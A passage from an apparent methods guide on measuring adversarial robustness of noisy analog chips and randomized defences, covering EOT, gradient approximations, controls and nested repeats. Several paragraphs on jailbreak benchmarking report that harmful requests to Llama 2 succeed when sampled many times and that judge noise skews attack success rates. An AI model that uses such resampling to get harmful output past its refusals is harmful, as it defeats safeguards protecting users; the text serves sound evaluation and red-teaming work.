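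A vote can also remove the protection that noise provides. Gao and colleagues show this with a model in which each input is a single number, drawn from around −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and an attacker can shift it by 1. The undefended classifier gets 84.1% of clean inputs right, and 59.4% of those stay right under attack. The defence adds a random number to each input. With the classifier adjusted for this noise, clean accuracy is 76.0%, and 65.8% of the correctly classified inputs stay right under attack. With enough votes, the random numbers cancel and the classifier behaves exactly like the undefended one, so it regains its accuracy and loses the extra robustness. If a product will use voting, testers should measure its robustness with the same number of votes.

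Voting also does not stop a persistent attacker. Lucas and colleagues studied randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. They compared this with a deterministic version that reuses the same noise. As the number of tries increased, the deterministic version's accuracy stayed constant, while the random version's accuracy fell below it, even with votes of 100 copies.

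The arithmetic is the same for a noisy chip. An attacker who submits an input with p = 0.3 ten times has a 56% chance of at least one success with an 11-pass vote, compared with 97% without the vote.

### Run a control with no attack

In Lucas and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell on ordinary test images that no one had adversarially altered. Noisy hardware can also cause errors without an attack. If a chip misclassifies a clean photograph on 10% of passes, it will make at least one error in ten fresh passes about 65% of the time. A test that counts every error on attacked inputs attributes errors like these to the attack.

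Attack success rate (ASR) has this problem even if it excludes images that the model misclassified before the attack. In each run, Lammie and colleagues use one clean pass to choose the images and a separate pass to test the attacked versions, so the noise can differ between the two passes.

If this procedure were applied to an "attack" that returns every image unchanged, a deterministic platform would give an ASR of zero, because the two predictions for each image would be identical. On the chip, the photograph that is classified correctly 90% of the time would pass the clean check with probability 0.9 and then be misclassified with probability 0.1, so it would count as a successful attack in 9% of runs.

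Lammie and colleagues checked whether ASR depends on a network's accuracy, and found a notable distortion only when accuracy was below 25%. But they ran this check on a floating-point network in software, where hardware noise can't produce successes. Their chip experiments could provide the missing control. They presented each attacked image alongside its clean original, partly to counteract drift, so comparing the clean predictions across their ten repeats would show how often an image fails with no attack.

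A tester can build the control into the experiment:

1. Run every clean input several times before the attack. Keep those that the model classifies correctly on more than half of the passes, and use this fixed set in every later run. When comparing two configurations, keep the inputs that meet this condition on both.
2. Run the clean inputs again, alternating them with the attacked ones so that both experience the same drift.
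3. Combine the clean results in the same way as the attacked results, with the same number of tries or votes.
4. Report both rates and the difference between them.

The second step needs fresh passes. If the tester had kept only the inputs that the model got right on all ten selection passes, reusing those passes as the control would give an error rate of zero, however noisy the system was.

Suppose a chip always classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, gets each of another 100 right on 90% of passes, and always gets the last 100 wrong. The fixed set will contain 900 images. With one try each, about 10 of them (1.1%) will fail without an attack. With ten tries, about 65 (7.2%) will fail at least once. If 30% of the images fail at least once in ten tries under attack, the attack adds about 23 percentage points.

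In language-model tests, the control can be much larger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model. None succeeded with one response per request, but half succeeded at least once with 100 responses per request at a common default temperature, as judged by a language model. A cruder check, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, although some of the responses were incoherent.

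Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar control on a Llama 2 model, sampling 50 responses at a high temperature to each of 160 unaltered requests. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent success may have come from having about 50 tries.

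### Match the tries and check the judge

Comparisons between attacks are misleading when each attack gets a different number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack got 392 responses to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the second got one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

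Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna when they changed the number of responses allowed per request. In their original test, an attack called rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception scored 32%. They then allowed both attacks five responses per request, which was fewer than before for rewriting and more for DeepInception. Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The test used 50 requests, and they did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much the results vary between runs.

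The judge can also add noise. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five language models, using another model to judge whether each response was harmful. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of a single one, ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The ranking of the attacks did not change, but at least one part of the study used only ten requests, so one changed result moved the score by 10 points. The drop in ASR disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so the judge's randomness had caused it.

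A single verdict per response estimates the judge's average failure rate for the model without bias, because chance "safe" verdicts offset chance "harmful" ones, although Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate ASR. Requiring ten verdicts to agree instead estimates how often the judge labels a response harmful every time, which is lower whenever its verdicts vary. If a judge labels a truly harmful response correctly 95% of the time, it will label that response harmful all ten times only 60% of the time. A majority vote would recover the judge's most common verdict and miss fewer such responses. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the verdicts repeatable, but the judge may then make the same mistake every time, so testers still need to compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

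## Build an attack that is strong enough for a noisy platform

Repeated runs measure how often one particular attack succeeds, but not whether a better attack would succeed more often. A tester who repeats a weak attack many times can therefore estimate its success rate precisely and may still overestimate the system's robustness.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) shows how large the error can be. Liu and Wei tested a defence that passes each image through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before a classifier labels it. The model adds random noise to the image and then removes noise in many small steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. It draws new random numbers on every pass, so it poses the same measurement problem as a noisy chip. Under PGD, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9%, with a reported uncertainty of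 0.2 points. When Liu and Wei used the same random numbers for the attack and the test, robust accuracy was 23.7%. Repeating the original test more times would have reduced the uncertainty but not the 48-point gap.

### One noise draw for the attack, another for the test

PGD follows the gradient, and on a noisy platform each gradient comes from one particular draw of the noise. The platform then judges the finished adversarial example under a different draw. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when an input survives this mismatch. If the classifier's scores change linearly with the input, the input stays correctly classified exactly when, for every rival class,

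lead / (‖g‖ · cos θ) > ‖δ‖

The lead is the correct class's score minus the rival's on the test pass, and ‖δ‖ is the length of the attacker's change. The lead shrinks fastest in one direction, at the rate ‖g‖, and θ is the angle between that direction and the attacker's direction. The left side is therefore the distance to the decision boundary in the attacker's direction.

Suppose the lead is 1 and ‖g‖ is 2. A perfectly aimed attack needs a length of 0.5. An attack that is 60 degrees off needs a length of 1, because cos 60° is 0.5, and at 90 degrees or more no length is enough. Noise protects the input by changing the best direction between the time the attack is computed and the time it is tested.

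Real networks aren't linear, so Däubener and Fischer add (L/2) · ‖δ‖ to the fraction's denominator for networks whose gradients change at a rate of at most L. An input that meets this stricter condition is certain to survive, but others can survive without meeting it. In their experiments, the linear formula predicted accuracy well for small perturbations, but hardly any images met the stricter condition when perturbations were large.

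### Average the gradient over several passes

The attacker can aim better by averaging. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient in each PGD step with the mean of m gradients, each from a fresh pass of the same image:

x_next = Π[ x + α · sign( (∇L_1 + … + ∇L_m) / m ) ]

Averaging the gradient over m independent passes divides its variance by m. Suppose one pixel's gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, with Gaussian noise. A single pass gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 25 passes reduces the standard deviation to 1 and gives the correct sign 84% of the time, and averaging 100 passes raises this to 98%.

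On an analog chip, back-to-back passes share slow read noise, so averaging m of them reduces the variance by less than a factor of m. Programming errors don't average out at all. That suits an attacker targeting the same chip with the same programming, because the averaged gradient correctly includes those errors.

Averaging gradients helps the attacker only up to a point, even if the noise is perfectly independent. An infinite m would give the attacker the exact mean gradient, but the test pass has its own noise and therefore its own best attack direction. The angle between that direction and the mean gradient can be close to 90 degrees if the mean gradient is small compared with the noise. Däubener and Fischer conclude that more attack samples reduce the protection from noise without eliminating it.

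The number of passes per gradient, m, is separate from the number of passes that the tester uses to score the finished attack. Däubener and Fischer used m = 100 to attack a network that randomly switches off some of its units. With one scoring pass per image, accuracy was 47.2% and the standard deviation over ten repeats was 0.70 points. Averaging the network's outputs over 100 scoring passes made the measurement steadier but did not strengthen the attack. Accuracy was 47.0%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.20 points.

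### When more steps can replace averaging

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified randomness as one way a defence can hide its gradients and look robust when it isn't. They broke such defences with EOT, which Athalye had developed with other colleagues, and it became the standard tool for evaluating them. Designers responded by adding more randomness. BaRT, for example, used 25 kinds of image transformation with random settings. It went unbroken for three years, until Sitawarin and colleagues defeated it in 2022 with a complicated attack tailored to it.

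Gao and colleagues tested whether attacks on the older defences had needed EOT at all. They took five defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT and attacked them with plain PGD, setting m to 1 so that there was no averaging and adjusting only the number and size of the steps. These attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against one defence, 200 gradient computations per image were enough, compared with 30,000 in the original attack.

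This works because each PGD step uses a new noise draw. If the steps are small, no single draw moves the image far, and the errors partly cancel across steps. More steps can therefore replace more averaging when the noise is weak.

With stronger noise, averaging gradients worked better than taking more steps for the same amount of computation. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds heavy random noise to its input, using 1,000 gradient computations per image. The attack succeeded on 34.8% of images with 1,000 steps and no averaging, and on 40.3% with 100 steps that each averaged ten gradients. A tester can make the same comparison on a chip to find out whether its noise is strong enough for averaging to help.

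### Averaging can't correct a wrong gradient

Averaging reduces random error in a gradient but not systematic error. Systematic error has been a problem in evaluations of diffusion defences, which run many steps. The usual way to compute an exact gradient stores every intermediate result from those steps, which takes a lot of memory, so many evaluations have used approximations instead. One of them, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if the defence had returned the image unchanged.

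Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compared approximate gradients (BPDA) with exact gradients on a defence that makes 1,500 small, noisy changes to each image. For both, they averaged 20 passes per gradient and scored each attacked image with 50 passes. Robust accuracy was 49.8% with BPDA and 6.1% with exact gradients. An earlier evaluation of a closely related version of the defence used BPDA with 150 scoring passes per image and reported 54.9%.

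Du and colleagues used gradient checkpointing to get exact gradients, saving only the intermediate images and recalculating each step when they needed it. This keeps memory use constant but doubles the time. The usual method ran out of memory after 150 of the 1,500 steps.

Estimates of the robustness of DiffPure, the best-known diffusion defence, have fallen as attacks have improved. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 in 2022, using approximate gradients. Lee and Kim questioned that method in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), and their own attack, using full gradients with EOT, reduced the figure to 46.8%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients with EOT and also found DiffPure weaker than its designers had claimed. Du and colleagues measured 42.8%. These studies used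 different samples of images, so the last few percentage points of the decline may not be due to stronger attacks.

By 2026, exact gradients had become practical for long random defences, but were still slow and not everyone used them. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new diffusion defence, averages 20 passes per gradient and tests on 512 images to limit computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with EOT because full gradients require too much computation. Du and colleagues' results suggest that BPDA scores should be treated as upper limits on robustness.

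Even a little adaptation to the defence can matter. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that view web-shop pages as images. A random-noise defence scored 39.6% against an attacker who didn't know about it, and 12.1% against one who did and averaged over just two noise draws per step. The 95% intervals, 28 to 51 and 5 to 20, don't overlap. For the lower score, failing on any of three altered versions of a page counts as a failure, so some of the drop comes from the extra tries.

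### Score the finished attack on fresh passes

Noise can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Many attacks check the model's answer after each step and stop at the first error. An altered image that fools a noisy model on only 10% of passes will almost certainly do so at least once in 100 checks, and the software will record a success.

Du and colleagues found this problem in an earlier attack on diffusion defences. The original evaluation reported 46.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure, but when they ran that attack and scored its saved images on 50 fresh passes, accuracy was 61.6%. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 42.8%, even under this stricter scoring.

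Picking the best step causes a milder version of the same error. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a diffusion defence's accuracy varied from step to step late in a PGD attack. Between steps 50 and 100, it averaged 28.1%, with a minimum of 21.9%. If a tester picks the step with the lowest accuracy, part of the result is luck. The tester should choose the final image by a fixed rule, such as the last step, and then score it on new passes.

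Du and colleagues also ran three trials on the same 60 images with different numbers of scoring passes. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was 5.4 percentage points with one pass per image and 1.7 points, or one image, with 50 passes. But they combined the 50 outputs into one answer, so the 50-pass result applies only to a product that combines outputs in the same way.

### Three ways to attack a chip

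An attacker can't get gradients directly from an analog chip, as they could from a software defence. A tester can instead build the attack in ordinary software and transfer it to the chip, build it on a simulation of the chip, or run a hardware-in-the-loop attack on the device itself.

Transferred attacks often fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. In *Defensive Approximation* (2020), a one-step version of PGD succeeded on every handwritten digit when built and tested on exact arithmetic, but the same attacked images succeeded only 12% of the time on hardware with approximate arithmetic. *David and Goliath* (2024) found that rounding a network's numbers to 8 or 16 bits changes the direction of its gradients, which weakens attacks built at full precision. A useful check is to test the same attacked images on both platforms, as *Breaking TinyML* (2026) does with 1,000 inputs.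 If they work in software but fail on the chip, the tester needs an attack built for the chip before drawing conclusions about robustness.

In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues at Purdue University compared attacks built with and without knowledge of the hardware. They simulated crossbars, the grids of memory devices that do the multiplication on an analog chip. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the least accurate of their three crossbar designs. The perturbation limit is the largest change allowed to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

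| Attack | Perturbation limit | Digital hardware | Crossbar, attack built on digital hardware | Crossbar, attack built on the crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with full knowledge of the weights | 1 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| PGD with full knowledge of the weights | 2 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| PGD on substitute networks | 4 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

In the first row, the crossbar appears to add 35.34 points of robustness. An attack that used the crossbar itself cut the gain to 9.20 points. In the last row, the attacker trains substitute networks on the target's answers and uses them to build the attack. When the answers came from the crossbar, the crossbar's accuracy fell far below that of digital hardware.

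The simulation always gives the same output current for the same voltages and conductances. The 35-point gain therefore came from a fixed mismatch between the crossbar and the digital hardware, and EOT would not have helped the attacker because there was no noise to average. Some of the remaining 9 points may also be an artefact. Roy and colleagues ran the forward pass on the simulated crossbar but computed the gradients as if its multiplications were exact, so the attack still had a systematic error.

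An attack built on an inaccurate simulation of a chip can be weaker than one built with no simulation at all. Roy and colleagues used the crossbar in the table to build an attack, then ran it against a more accurate design. Robust accuracy was 43.45% under this attack, compared with 17.56% under an attack built on ordinary digital hardware. A tester who attacks a simulation of a chip should therefore confirm that the attack also works on the chip.

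The Purdue group later tested networks trained on adversarial examples. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) report that the crossbar raised accuracy under PGD by 5 to 10 points when the attack was larger than those used in training. They used only attacks built without the crossbar. They acknowledge that hardware-in-the-loop attacks had greatly reduced the earlier gain, so the new gains may also shrink under such attacks.

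The IBM study went further by attacking a physical chip. To run PGD with the chip in the loop on 1,000 images, Lammie and colleagues needed the weights that were actually on the chip rather than the intended ones. They estimated them and computed the gradients in three steps:

1. They sent 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and recorded the outputs.
2. They found the weights that best explained those outputs. Each output wire has 256 weights, so 2,000 measurements leave plenty to average out the random noise.
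3. They put these weights into a software copy of the network, along with the inputs to each layer and the final outputs that they had recorded from the chip, and computed the gradients there.

These attacks succeeded more often on the chip than attacks built on IBM's software model of it, but less often than attacks on the simulated digital accelerator, so some robustness remained. The conductances can also drift during the slow attack, which the team could offset by estimating the weights again.

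The remaining robustness may partly reflect the attack's limits. The estimated weights average out much of the read noise, but the recorded layer inputs and outputs come from individual noisy passes, and the published method doesn't average gradients over several passes. The software copy also treats steps such as rounding as if they had simple gradients. Repeating the test with m set to 1, 5 and 20 would show how much the noise hindered the attack.

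That would take a lot of computation but is not impossible. With 1,000 images, 50 steps and 20 passes per gradient, the attack needs a million passes. The chip could process the 20 passes within a step in a continuous stream because they are independent, but it can't stream successive steps because each PGD step depends on the previous one.

### Real robustness or a failed attack?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the robustness that remains after averaging. Liu and Wei attribute most of a diffusion defence's apparent robustness to poor attacks. In their test, EOT lowered robust accuracy from 71.9% to 59.3%, still far above the 23.7% measured when the attack and test shared the same random numbers. They also compared attack directions, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. Attacks built under two different noise draws had a similarity of 0.08. Using EOT raised an attack's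 similarity to the best attack for a given draw to only 0.17.

Gao and colleagues are also sceptical. They argue that random defences work by introducing errors into the model and lose their effect as the model learns to tolerate the randomness. But Däubener and Fischer treat the protection as a real consequence of noise, since an attacker can't target a decision boundary that doesn't exist yet.

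The disagreement is largely about what the attacker can know. A software defence gets its random numbers from a program, and an attacker who learns the seed can predict them, but nobody can predict the read noise on an analog chip. A test with shared random numbers therefore makes the attacker unrealistically powerful for that kind of noise. The result is still a useful lower limit on robust accuracy, because an attacker who knows the noise in advance can always do at least as well as one who doesn't. For Liu and Wei's defence, the robust accuracy against an attacker who can't predict the noise should lie between 23.7% and 59.3%, provided that PGD came close to finding the best attack for each fixed draw.

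To get the same two limits for a chip, a tester can run a simulation with the noise frozen for the lower limit and an attack with EOT for the upper one. The lower limit applies only if the simulation matches the chip well. Programming errors need different treatment because an attacker with access to the device can measure them, as the IBM team did. Robustness that depends on those errors protects only against attackers who can't get that access.

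Lammie and colleagues found that the IBM chip also resisted Square and OnePixel, which don't use gradients. This is some evidence that hidden gradients aren't the whole explanation. But noise can disrupt these attacks too. If one of Square's changes reduces the correct class's lead by 0.01 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, comparing one pass before the change with one pass after it will correctly show a reduction only 64% of the time. Averaging 25 passes for each image raises this to 96%.

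*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that randomly rescales the model's raw scores. The paper applies this kind of averaging to Square, with up to 100 queries per step. With up to ten queries per step, Square succeeded on almost 80% of images against one earlier random defence and about 70% against two others. The new defence resisted the attack better, partly because a wider range of random scales forces the attacker to average more queries.

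### Look for a plateau before counting repeats

The tester should strengthen the attack until its success rate stops rising, and only then begin the repeated runs. Here are invented attack success rates (ASR) for a pilot test on 200 images that the chip normally classifies correctly:

| Passes per gradient (m) | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 52% |
| 5 | 55% | 61% |
| 20 | 62% | 64% |
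| 80 | 63% | 64% |

Ten repeats of the attack in the top left would each give an ASR of about 41% and miss a third of the successes. ASR has levelled off by 200 steps and m = 20, and four times as much averaging produces no visible gain. Each image changes ASR by half a percentage point, so the pilot can't detect very small gains.

A plateau can be false, however. An attack with a systematically wrong gradient also stops improving, just at too low a level. The tester therefore needs several checks:

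1. **More steps.** Double the number of steps, using a smaller step size as well as the original one, until ASR stops rising.
2. **More averaging.** Increase m with the number of steps fixed. Then compare a few well-averaged steps with many single-pass steps at the same total cost.
3. **A gradient-free attack.** Run Square or a similar attack, averaging several passes for each comparison. If it beats PGD, the gradients are misleading.
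4. **A transferred attack.** Test images from an attack on ordinary software. If they fool the chip more often than the hardware-in-the-loop attack does, that attack isn't working properly.

All of these comparisons should use the same images and fresh scoring passes, and the perturbation limit must stay fixed. Lammie and colleagues increased the number of steps and the size of the perturbation together in their main curves, so either could explain a rise. Their fuller plots vary the two separately, so those are the ones to check for a plateau.

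*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) runs most of these checks on a random defence, including PGD with 10 to 100 steps. Robust accuracy fell with every increase in steps, which the paper rightly presents as a sign that the attack was working. Because accuracy was still falling at 100 steps, the score is only an upper limit on robustness, and the paper acknowledges that stronger attacks might lower it further.

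The attack was more clearly too weak in the Purdue simulations. Simulating the crossbar was so slow that Roy and colleagues limited their hardware-in-the-loop Square attack to 30 queries per image. With that limit, even the undefended digital network kept 67.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In their other experiments, an attack with 1,000 queries and a perturbation half as large had cut its accuracy to 9.3%. The crossbar scored about the same as the digital network in the 30-query test, but an attack this weak is poor evidence of how robust either one is.

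Once the attack has passed these checks, the tester should fix its settings, run it on the full test set and save the attacked inputs. Saving them allows repeated scoring without rerunning the attack. In Du and colleagues' experiments, 50 scoring passes took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes to run the attack again. Repeated scoring doesn't capture the attack's own randomness, so the tester should also rerun the attack a few times with different seeds.

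## Arrange the repeats across chips, programmings, time and serving conditions

Even when the attack is strong and its settings are fixed, "ten repeats" can mean several things. Testers can run the attacked inputs ten times on one chip without rewriting the weights, rewrite the weights before each run, or use ten chips. A paper could label any of these "n = 10", since each gives ten scores, a mean and a standard deviation. In the table, a programming is one complete writing of the weights to a chip.

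| Ten repeats | What differs between the scores | What the mean describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passes after one programming | Read noise, output noise and drift | This chip with its present weights |
| Ten programmings of one chip | All of those, plus programming errors | This chip, whenever someone programs it |
| Ten chips, each programmed once | All of those, plus manufacturing differences | Chips of this type |

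Ten passes run after the chip is programmed once all share the same programming error, and averaging them doesn't remove it. Counting them as independent repeats when the claim is about the chip in general is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication.

### How the error shrinks at each level

The levels are nested: each pass belongs to one programming, and each programming belongs to one chip. For C chips, P programmings per chip and R passes per programming,

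variance of the mean = (chip variance)/C + (programming variance)/(CP) + (pass variance)/(CPR)

Each variance is the square of the standard deviation that its level adds, and the standard error is the square root of the total. Extra passes shrink only the last term, extra programmings shrink the last two, and extra chips shrink all three.

Suppose a chip has a standard deviation of 2 points between programmings and 0.5 points between passes. If the claim is only about this chip, variation between chips doesn't matter. A tester who programs the chip once and makes ten passes sees only the variation between passes, so the standard error appears to be 0.5/√10, or 0.16 points, when it is actually √(2² + 0.5²/10), or about 2.0. Programming the chip ten times, with one pass each time, uses the same number of runs and reduces the standard error to √(2²/10 + 0.5²/10), or about 0.65. Neither experiment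 supports a claim about other chips, because testing one chip doesn't show how much chips differ.

If chips also differ from each other with a standard deviation of 1 point, 40 runs can estimate the average for all chips of this type with very different precision:

| Chips | Programmings per chip | Passes per programming | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 1.05 |
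| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.45 |

With a single chip, the standard error can't fall below 1 point however many runs the tester makes.

The formula covers only the hardware. If every chip gets the same test images, an unusually easy set of images raises every score, and adding chips won't correct that. Every chip runs every image, so images and chips are crossed rather than nested. *Design and Analysis of Benchmarking Experiments for Distributed Internet Services*, a paper on Facebook's server tests, also treats user requests and host machines as crossed sources of variation.

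### Separating the levels in real data

A tester rarely knows these variances in advance but can estimate them by repeating at two levels. Here are invented robust accuracies for one chip, in percent:

| Programming | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59.6 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Second | 63.9 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| Third | 61.7 | 62.4 | 61.3 | 61.8 |
| Fourth | 64.6 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 64.6 |

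The variance within each row averages 0.255 over the four rows, so the standard deviation between passes is about 0.5 points. The variance of the four row means is 3.89. A little of that comes from the passes, because each mean averages only three of them. Subtracting 0.255/3 leaves 3.80, so the standard deviation between programmings is about 1.95 points.

The overall mean is 62.5, with a standard error of √(3.89/4), or 0.99 points. Treating the twelve scores as independent would give 0.53. The 95% intervals differ even more, because four programmings provide much less information than twelve independent runs would. The correct interval is 62.5 ± 3.1, and the mistaken one is 62.5 ± 1.2.

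Computer scientists have made this mistake before. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, looked at 90 papers from 2011 that measured how fast programs ran, and found that 71 ignored uncertainty. A very small number started a program several times and timed it repeatedly after each start, but seem to have analysed these two levels of repeats as if there were only one. Some compilers also add variation, much like programming noise, because they turn the same source code into a slightly different program each time. Timing one compiled copy repeatedly misses that variation. Kalibera and Jones extend the nested model to any number of levels and derive the number of repeats at each level that gives the narrowest interval in the time available.

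Averaging the row variances assumes that passes vary by about the same amount after every programming and on every chip. NIST's *Analysis of repeatability*, part of a handbook for measurement laboratories, recommends plotting the standard deviation of each group of repeats before combining them. If one chip is much noisier than the others, the tester should report that chip separately.

### How much real chips differ

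Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, repeated their tests across chips and across runs on the same chip. They picked five chips at random from the ten they had made and ran 4,078 small images of arrows through each ten times. The weights are built into the circuit as fixed-size capacitors, so there is no programming step to repeat.

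On any one chip, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation below 0.14 points. Average accuracy was below the software version's by 0.84 points on the best chip and 2.18 on the worst. A range of 1.34 points among five chips suggests a standard deviation between chips of about 0.6. A team with only one of these chips could have calculated a standard error below 0.05 points from ten runs, but another chip's average accuracy would typically have differed by more than ten times that amount.

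Across all chips and runs, 90.3% of images always got the same answer as in software. For most of the rest, the circuit had to compare two nearly equal voltages. Adversarial examples often lie close to a decision boundary too, so chips may well differ more under attack, but Raghav and colleagues tested only clean images.

Chips from one small batch may also be more alike than chips in general. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare divides manufacturing variation into differences between chips on a wafer (the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips), between wafers and between production lots. Ten chips from one wafer are false repeats if the claim is about the whole product line.

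For someone who buys a single device, the variation between chips may matter more than the average. If the standard deviation is 1 point between chips and 2 points between programmings, the long-run scores of devices programmed once at the factory will have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points. Testing more chips gives a more precise estimate of this variation but doesn't reduce it.

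Training adds another level of repeats if the claim is about a training method rather than one trained network. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, report variation from noise and from training separately. One of their clean accuracies is 71.95 ± 3.05 ± 1.06, where the first standard deviation is over ten draws of simulated weight noise and the second is over three networks trained from different random seeds. With stronger noise, the same training method scored 47.09 ± 2.54 ± 3.64, so accuracy varied more between networks than between noise draws. When they added noise of that strength during training, the result was 59.39 ± 2.64 ± 0.10. A single combined figure would have hidden this fall in variation between networks, although three networks are very few for estimating a standard deviation.

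Feng and colleagues' table of accuracies from their noise simulator has no measure of spread. It shows improvements of 1.43 to 5.3 points on image classification, and a reader can't tell whether the smaller ones would still appear with a new draw of the noise.

### What the IBM team's ten repeats cover

In their preprint, Lammie and colleagues don't say whether they reprogrammed the IBM chip between its ten repeats. They describe writing the weights before a hardware-in-the-loop attack and call reprogramming after every adversarial example undesirable, but neither settles the question. If all ten repeats followed one programming, the published error bars leave out programming noise and are too small for a claim about the chip in general.

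The arrangement of repeats also affects how to compare the chip with its software model. A simulator can easily draw new programming errors, so ten simulated repeats may be ten programmings, while ten repeats on the chip are ten passes on one programming. Their standard deviations would then measure different things. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) uses a simulator in which each simulated chip keeps its own noise pattern from one call to the next, because real chips don't redraw their errors between inputs. A tester can use such a simulator to reproduce whichever arrangement the hardware test used.

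Lammie and colleagues also argue that adversarial examples made for one analog chip are specific to it, and so not useful for attacking many chips at once. They describe experiments on only one chip, which can't test this claim. Some of their results suggest otherwise, since images built on the software model still fooled the real chip, though less often than images built on the chip itself. A direct test would build a set of attacked images on each of three chips and run every set on all three. This would give three success rates for images run on the chip they were built on and six for images run on a different chip. If the six are nearly as high as the three, an attacker needs only one chip to attack the others.

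### Drift changes the thing under test

Drift differs from the other sources because it pushes the scores in a consistent direction. Lammie and colleagues simulated the clean accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network at three ages, with ten repeats at each:

| Time since programming | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.06% | 0.28 points |
| One day | 83.71% | 0.52 points |
| One week | 80.87% | 0.62 points |

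The network lost 6.2 points in a week, about 22 times the initial standard deviation. If a tester averaged runs from across that week, the score would depend on when the runs were made. The standard deviation also more than doubled, so a value measured on a freshly programmed chip will be too small for a chip programmed a week earlier.

In the main comparison, the same software model scored 84.85%, which falls between the fresh and one-day figures. The preprint gives no age for that score. Drift could explain the difference, but so could another simulation setting.

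Robustness, measured here as a low attack success rate (ASR), tended to rise with drift, and most of the change came in the first day. Clean accuracy fell at the same time. If ASR were 50% on the fresh network, robust accuracy would be 43.5%. A week later, ASR would have to fall to 46% just to keep robust accuracy the same. If it fell by less, the network would look more robust by ASR but less robust by robust accuracy.

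An old attack can also make drift look protective. If a tester builds adversarial examples on a fresh chip and scores them a week later, the weights have drifted and the examples match them less closely. The tester should rebuild the attack at each age before concluding that drift made the chip more robust.

The effect of drift grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so the weights drift about as much between the first minute and the tenth as between the first day and the tenth. An hour-long test that starts one hour after programming doubles the age of the weights. If the same test starts after a day, their age grows by only 4%, and they drift about one-seventeenth as much. Waiting a day therefore makes repeats more alike, but it is only appropriate if people will also use the chip at that age. Tests after an hour, a day and a week show the effect of ageing better than tests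 at equal intervals. The tester should log the time since programming for each run.

### Interleave the inputs and shuffle the configurations

Drift is one reason to alternate clean and attacked inputs, as Lammie and colleagues did. If they had run all the clean images on a fresh chip and the attacked ones a day later, errors caused by drift would have counted as successful attacks. At the simulated accuracies above, this schedule would have given even unaltered images an ASR of at least 3.8%.

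The order of configurations matters for the same reason. Suppose A and B are equally robust, but drift lowers the score by 0.1 points with each run. If the tester runs A ten times and then B ten times, B looks one point worse. Alternating them cuts the false difference to 0.1 points, and tossing a coin to decide which goes first in each pair makes it zero on average.

Random order also protects against disturbances that come and go regularly. If the air conditioning switches on during every second run and two configurations strictly alternate, it will affect the same configuration each time.

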